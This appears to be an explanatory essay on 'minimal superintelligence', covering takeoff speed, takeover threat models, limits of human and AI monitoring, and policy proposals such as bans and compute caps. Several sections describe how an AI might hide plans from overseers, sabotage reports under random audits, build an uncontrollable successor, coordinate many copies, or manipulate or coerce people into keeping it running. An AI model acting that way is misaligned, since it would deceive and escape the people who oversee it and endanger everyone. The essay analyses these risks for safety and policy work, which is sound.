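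On its own, this model supports a fast takeoff. If an AI were only 10 percent better than the best human at each of seven layers of a project, it would finish in about half the time, because 1.1⁷ is about 1.95. Newman still expects a slow passage, because training a leading model takes a lot of time and hardware and much of AI research is routine work. He doesn't know whether superintelligent researchers would speed up AI development by a factor of three or a thousand. That depends on whether people keep missing breakthroughs that the existing data would support, or whether each breakthrough requires a long series of ordinary experiments.

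Newman also expects AI to master engineering tasks one after another. It might go from hopeless to excellent at a task in a single generation of models, but the hardest tasks, which involve many layers of planning, would come last. Part of his argument relied on AI struggling with anything new, as it did when he was writing. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 have made that part out of date, but the need for chips and experiments remains.

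Additional computing power may also yield smaller and smaller gains in ability. Genewein and colleagues note that if each equal gain in ability requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, even exponential growth in compute produces only steady progress. Yudkowsky describes a case with even weaker returns, in which an AI that puts *w* units of work into improving itself gets back only log(*w*) units. With a thousand units of work, it gains about 6.908 units. Putting those into self-improvement as well raises the total gain to only about 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

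Data could run short as well. Companies have already trained their models on much of the useful text people have written, and some skills leave little text behind. Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome this fairly smoothly by having AI generate its own experience in simulations and in the real world. That should work well for programming, where a computer can run and test the code, but it may work badly for diplomacy, where a simulated negotiator is only as realistic as the model behind it. A shortage of good data might therefore barely slow automated AI research but delay the minimal threshold by years.

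Self-improvement could in theory produce hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with ability and ability reaches infinity in finite time. Genewein and colleagues point out that in real systems, such growth usually slows long before then and forms an S-shaped curve. They say nobody knows where the slowdown would begin for AI research. If it began just above the level of the best human experts, rapid progress would end near the minimal threshold. But there is no obvious reason for limits on chips, data or algorithms to take effect at that level.

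### Growth without a feedback loop

The strongest replies to the slow view don't depend on Good's argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that global research effort increases by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive labor of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Once AI contributes about as much as humans do, total research effort will grow at a rate closer to AI's.

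For example, suppose AI does 1 percent as much research as people do, and its contribution grows tenfold a year. It would equal the human contribution after about two years and be about a hundred times as large after four. This only requires existing trends in chips, spending and algorithms to continue for a few years after AI becomes able to do the work, even if no system designs its successor. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that advanced AI would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

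They accept that the speed-up would be uneven. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance quickly because their researchers can rely on reasoning and simulation. Particle physics and drug development would advance more slowly because their experiments are expensive or take a long time. AI research falls in between because its experiments run on computers, but the largest take months and cost a lot.

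Yudkowsky disputes the claim that gains in intelligence require exponentially more effort. He argues from the fossil record that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to get from earlier apelike ancestors to *Homo erectus*. People have also made all their technological progress without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its gains to build larger and faster versions of itself, so he expects it to progress much faster than people have. But evolution and engineering may face different obstacles, and the history of human brains is weak evidence about how many chips the next advance in AI will need.

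The evidence so far is stronger for acceleration than for an explosion. METR's estimate suggests that AI was already speeding up its own development by late 2026, before anyone had built a system that could replace the best researchers, let alone every expert. Minimal superintelligence is therefore unlikely to start the takeoff. It is harder to say how fast progress will be when AI crosses the threshold, because that depends on *r*, the supply of chips and how slowly AI learns its last few tasks.

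The speed of progress also affects whether anyone would notice the crossing. If research moved at five times the human pace, developers would make two and a half years' worth of progress in the time it took testers to run a six-month comparison between a system and the best experts. The system would already be obsolete when the testers finished.

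## Whether a system that only just passes is dangerous

If testers can't keep up with the systems they test, people will have to decide how to handle a minimal superintelligence before they know they have one. It would be slightly better than anyone alive at hacking, biology, strategy and negotiation. But a single copy would face billions of people, who run the power stations and could switch off its chips.

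### One system against everyone

Raemon thinks that AI smarter than any individual is not much of a threat in itself, and that people could build it without everyone dying. Raemon considers "overwhelming superintelligence", meaning AI that humanity could not resist, far more dangerous because it could outthink humanity as a whole and would take any small mismatch between its goals and human goals to an extreme.

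Suppose a company tells an AI to raise its customer satisfaction scores. A minimal superintelligence might rig the survey a little more cleverly than a dishonest manager would, and an auditor might still catch the fraud. An overwhelming superintelligence might take control of everything that could lower the score, including the auditors.

Physical limits support Raemon's view. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, the physician John Sotos points out that even a brilliant plan may require things that don't exist yet, such as seven billion doses of vaccine-resistant smallpox. While the AI waits for them, people have time to stop it.

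Surprise is a bigger problem for this view. Raemon makes an exception for a weaker AI that understands its own situation and could use surprise to become overwhelmingly intelligent. A minimal superintelligence might do this, since hiding a plan is a cognitive task and the system would be better at it than the best human spy. But if it is only slightly better, it can still get caught, especially when hundreds of people are looking and only one of them has to succeed.

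### What it could build

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that AI able to do everything the smartest people can would keep its advantages in speed and memory. Because it is software, it could also redesign itself far more quickly than people can. On this view, the main danger of a minimal superintelligence is the more capable AI it could go on to build.

Raemon's post gave only a parenthetical mention to AI that might quickly become overwhelming. One commenter thought this was a mistake, because people should handle AI that is already uncontrollable differently from AI that could build an uncontrollable successor. If precautions can't control an AI, the only protection is not to build it. An AI that still has to build its successor needs things people can withhold, such as thousands of chips and access to the training software.

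The commenter thought it very likely that AI near the minimal level could build an uncontrollable successor within months or years if it was given or stole the necessary resources, but less obvious that it could do so with extremely limited resources. Another commenter asked what would keep the resources that limited. AI companies already use their models to develop the next ones, so the simplest route to a stronger system is for the owner of a minimal superintelligence to ask it to build one.

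An AI acting against its owner's wishes might have a reason to wait before building a more intelligent successor, because the successor might not share its goals. People take the same risk when they build advanced AI, but a company racing its rivals might go ahead anyway.

### Many copies

Raemon also worries about people giving a lot of freedom to large numbers of moderate superintelligences, each carefully controlled and harmless by itself. They might never do anything openly hostile, and could remain very useful while subtly steering events to gain more power.

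Raemon compares this to Neanderthals sharing the planet with modern humans, but concedes that individual Neanderthals may have been about as intelligent as modern humans. Modern humans may have won because they were better at acquiring and sharing innovations. If so, the example suggests that how well a group cooperates can matter more than its members' individual intelligence.

A commenter argued that counting copies is misleading, because an "instance" could mean a single line of reasoning, one company's systems or everything running the same code. The danger depends on how well the systems coordinate. The most cautious estimate therefore compares all machine intelligence with as much human intelligence as people can coordinate.

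It is uncertain how well AI systems work in large groups. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the blogger Noah Smith (2026) describes an argument by the writer Ramez Naam that swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people believe. If Naam is right, a million copies of a system might achieve much less than a million times what one copy can.

Copies of an AI can fail together without coordinating. Suppose 10,000 human managers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing from their employers during a crisis. On average, ten will steal, and the rest can help deal with them. If 10,000 copies of one AI hold those jobs and all respond to the crisis in the same way, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that every one of them steals. The average number of thefts is the same, but if the copies steal, there are no honest managers left to deal with them.

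People could also lose control gradually. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) describes how organizations could hand more and more decisions to AI because doing so makes them more effective. Armies and companies may feel unable to hold back while their rivals go ahead. The AI only has to be better than people at the jobs it takes over, so a minimal superintelligence would be more than capable enough.

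Perfectly obedient AI can be dangerous too. The dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues call it, predicts that the first group to build superintelligence will keep control of it and gain military and economic power over everyone else. Even a democracy that won this race could fall to a coup by whoever controlled the system. A coup normally requires many officers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and some may refuse. Millions of loyal copies of the AI could do much of their work, even if each was only slightly better than the person it replaced.

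### Danger below the threshold

Sotos argues that superintelligence deserves less attention because people with narrower AI could already destroy civilization. An AI can do harm only by acting through something else, such as nuclear weapons or biotechnology, and people already control those. Software that helps someone design a deadly microbe must also come before superintelligence, since a system that excels at everything has to be able to do that.

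He supports this with a formula. If *N* people act independently, and each has a probability *P* of ending civilization in any given year, civilization's median remaining lifetime in years is

ln(0.5) ÷ (*N* × ln(1 − *P*)).

With 3,000 biologists who each have a one-in-a-million chance per year, the median wait is 231 years. Adding an AI as dangerous as one biologist shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median wait is 23 years, and the AI shortens it by less than seven hours.

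These results depend on the AI being about as dangerous as one biologist. Sotos also considers an AI with a 5 percent chance of ending civilization each year, which adds as much risk as about 50,000 more biologists. In the world with 3,000 biologists, that AI would cut the median time until civilization ends from 231 years to about 13. Sotos replies that 50,000 people able to end civilization are a nearer and more probable danger than software with the goal of killing everyone. That may be a good reason to work on biotechnology first, but his formula doesn't show that superintelligence is unimportant.

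Smith also wants to shift attention away from the intelligence explosion. In November 2026, he wrote that almost every discussion of AI safety he encountered was about whether AI would soon improve itself, and whether to slow progress to prevent an explosion. He was increasingly skeptical that this was the right debate. The following month, *AI biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026) called the danger of engineered diseases the most pressing issue facing humanity. The human body has vulnerabilities, as computer code does. Natural germs exploit them by accident, but a person with AI could do so deliberately.

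This danger requires only an AI that is good at biology and one person willing to misuse it, not an intelligence explosion or a lead on every task. The speed of AI progress would still affect how much time people have to prepare. Better defenses against disease would not prevent a coup or a gradual loss of control.

A system might be the world's best biologist for years before it crossed the minimal threshold, so the threshold would come far too late as a warning about engineered diseases. It could also come too late to warn of AI takeover, which may not require a system to outperform human experts at every task. One commenter on Raemon's post proposed the term "takeover-capable AI" to describe the danger directly.

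The warning might come only slightly late for takeover, however. Seizing power is a long project that involves remembering past failures and learning from them, which AI agents still did poorly in late 2026. If these abilities are among the last that AI acquires, it could become capable of takeover shortly before it becomes minimally superintelligent.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

The best-known case for extreme danger is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

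1. AI will eventually gain whatever ability allows humans, but not chimpanzees, to build rockets and cities, and will then surpass humans.
2. Powerful AI will probably have goals of its own and pursue them stubbornly, because that is useful for many tasks.
3. Current training methods don't let developers choose those goals reliably.
4. Most goals are easier to achieve with more energy and materials, so the AI would eventually take resources that people need to survive.
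5. People would be unable to stop it.

For the third step, Soares uses an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favored people who left more descendants, but people later invented contraception. Similarly, he told the podcast Clearer Thinking, an AI that mostly does what people want during training might not do so at all once it became smarter.

The book describes superintelligence as AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, which is close to the minimal threshold. Its online supplement, If Anyone Builds It, uses the word for a higher level of ability, which it calls "plausibly overkill" for causing human extinction. The book's takeover story begins with AI that is only slightly smarter than humans. The argument therefore doesn't depend on a large lead at the start, and might not depend on a lead on every task.

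The fifth step is the hardest to establish for a system with a small lead. The story shows one way such an AI might win, but not how likely that is. The third step has more support from people who build AI. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic as saying "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment means making an AI's goals match what its developers intend. Experts still disagree widely about the overall danger. The estimates of the chance of extinction listed by Amadori and colleagues include more than 95 percent from Yudkowsky, 50 percent from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and zero from Yann LeCun.

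Yudkowsky and Soares compare controlling superintelligence to landing a spacecraft on Mars. Steven Adler explains in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that engineers can only approximate the real conditions until the craft enters the Martian atmosphere. If Raemon is right that people could survive a hostile minimal superintelligence, it could serve as a test flight, letting developers learn from its failures before building anything stronger. If a small lead is enough for takeover, developers would have to control the system on the first try, as engineers must with the landing.

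### An AI population that could survive without people

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed a milestone more closely related to human extinction. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, robots and power supplies, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

At first, the AI systems might run more copies of themselves on existing chips by making their software more efficient. Eventually, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, and build new data centers and power stations. They would also need to repair everything that broke and, to keep growing, make scientific discoveries that people never made.

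Cotra studies whether AI could take over the world, and AI would need to reach her milestone, self-sufficiency, before it could kill everyone without destroying itself. People could also watch for steps toward it. She thinks phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" make people stop paying attention and mean very different things to different readers. People reveal their beliefs more clearly when they have to say whether machines could keep civilization running after a plague killed everyone.

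She thought a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

The milestone depends on both what AI can do and how widely people deploy it. Cotra considers this an advantage. She expects the companies that make AI and chips to automate their own work within a couple of years of AI becoming able to do it, and thinks that anyone who doesn't expect this disagrees with her about the future in an important way.

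A minimal superintelligence might not be self-sufficient, since it could run on one computer in a building that people maintain. A self-sufficient population of AIs might fall short of minimal superintelligence if the best human poet still wrote better poems. Cotra warns against waiting until AI is self-sufficient to take precautions, because it might take over while it still relies on people, and manipulate or coerce them into keeping its power on.

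### Checking work that no expert can match

A minimal superintelligence would review its own work better than any person could, because finding mistakes is also a cognitive task. No unaided expert could reliably check everything it did.

Human review would still be useful, because many answers are easier to check than to find. A computer can check a formal proof, and a chemist can test whether a new catalyst works. If the system's lead is small, an expert given ten times as long might catch most of its mistakes. Checking is hardest when the results take years to appear, as with advice on a peace treaty, or when the system is trying to hide something.

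The amount of work also makes review difficult. If 10,000 copies each write ten reports a day, and an expert can review 20 a day, reviewing them all would take 5,000 experts. Suppose the company instead reviews a random 1 percent. If 300 reports contain deliberate sabotage, the sample has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only one report does, the chance is 1 percent. Random checks are therefore much better at revealing repeated misconduct than at preventing a single disastrous act.

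*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how developers already commonly use one advanced AI agent to review another's actions and written reasoning. If the system under review were minimally superintelligent, a weaker monitor might miss what it was doing, and an equally capable monitor might have the same faults. A trustworthy monitor could let people oversee a system they couldn't check alone, but they would first have to establish that the monitor was trustworthy.

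*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Risks also now emerge while companies are still developing their systems, according to AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), so waiting until a system is ready for release may be too late.

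### What a narrow lead would be worth

Most of the benefit of a minimal superintelligence would come from making the best expert's skill widely available. Suppose the best doctor diagnoses 95 percent of cases correctly, the median doctor 80 percent, and the AI 96 percent. If the AI diagnosed a million patients who would otherwise see a median doctor, it would get 160,000 more cases right. Matching the best doctor accounts for 150,000 of them, and beating that doctor adds only 10,000.

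The AI could do the same in law, teaching and engineering, and it could combine ideas from more fields than any one person has mastered. Even the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on superintelligence, begins by acknowledging that AI may bring unprecedented health and prosperity.

Delay therefore has a downside. Suppose a minimal superintelligence would save five million lives a year. A one-year delay would lose those five million lives. But because the world has about eight billion people, the delay would save more lives than that on average if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points. The case for delay then depends on whether people would use the extra year to make AI safer.

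Aguirre favors "Tool AI", which he argues could provide many of the benefits without the greatest risks. He thinks it could transform medicine, science and education without combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Separate tools might miss some connections between fields, but a tool for diagnosing disease would provide most of the gain in the example above.

The benefits may also arrive slowly. Smith observed in 2026 that most people used AI every day but lived much as before, and that productivity growth was decent but not amazing. Better diagnoses help patients only if hospitals use them. And the AI's owners might keep much of the money it makes.

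### Can a law use a line that no test can certify?

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will do it safely and keep control of the result, and until the public strongly supports it. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures. Its call for a ban doesn't define superintelligence, but its introduction says that AI companies aim to build AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

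That wording requires a larger lead than the minimal threshold but allows some exceptions. It also doesn't specify whether "all humans" means each person separately or everyone working together. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described the target as AI "vastly more capable than humans", which suggests an even larger lead. Aguirre wants to stop earlier, at full AGI, which only has to match the top experts but must also be highly autonomous.

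| System | Minimal superintelligence? | Covered by the Statement's wording? | Full AGI (Aguirre)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better than every expert at everything, but needs human direction | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Autonomous and far better than everyone at everything except judging wine | No | Yes | Yes |
| Matches the top experts at everything and can run a company alone | No | No | Yes |
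| Better than any biologist at designing deadly microbes, but useless at everything else | No | No | No |

The minimal threshold would be a poor legal limit, because a company could evade it by leaving its system bad at one task. The wording "essentially all" closes that loophole, but courts would have to decide how many exceptions it allows. A ban on development must also apply before the system is finished, so even a perfect test of finished systems would come too late to enforce it.

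The policy writer Dean Ball called the Statement counterproductive. He didn't see how existing research could continue if developers had to prove safety first, and he feared that enforcement would require a global body with almost unchecked power. The physicist Max Tegmark replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball answered that restrictions on child labor are far easier to implement. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that a vague statement can still show people how many others share their concern, and that specific plans can come later.

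A signatory quoted in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a demand for adequate safety measures. On that reading, developers would have to show that a system was safe, which is very hard, but regulators wouldn't have to prove that it was superintelligent, which is impossible. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Osborne and Barez (2026) argue that better tools for measuring AI safety are urgently needed.

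Aguirre's main proposal is to limit computing power, which is easier to measure. He wants governments to track how much of it companies use for AI and set hard caps on both training and running systems, with security features in the chips to help enforce the caps. He thinks enforcement is feasible because only a few companies make these chips. He would also hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence. Courts could apply that rule case by case, but it would be little use after a catastrophe that made lawsuits impossible.

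Caps on computing would need regular revision. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year. At that rate, after three years a company under the same cap could get results that would originally have taken 27 times as much computing. A cap could also miss a small program that designs deadly microbes, so a law would need separate rules for dangerous skills.

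Laws often use a measurable limit to prevent something harder to define. Speed limits exist to prevent dangerous driving, but police only have to measure speed. Similarly, a law could aim to prevent uncontrolled superintelligence while inspectors checked computing power, autonomy and specific dangerous skills.
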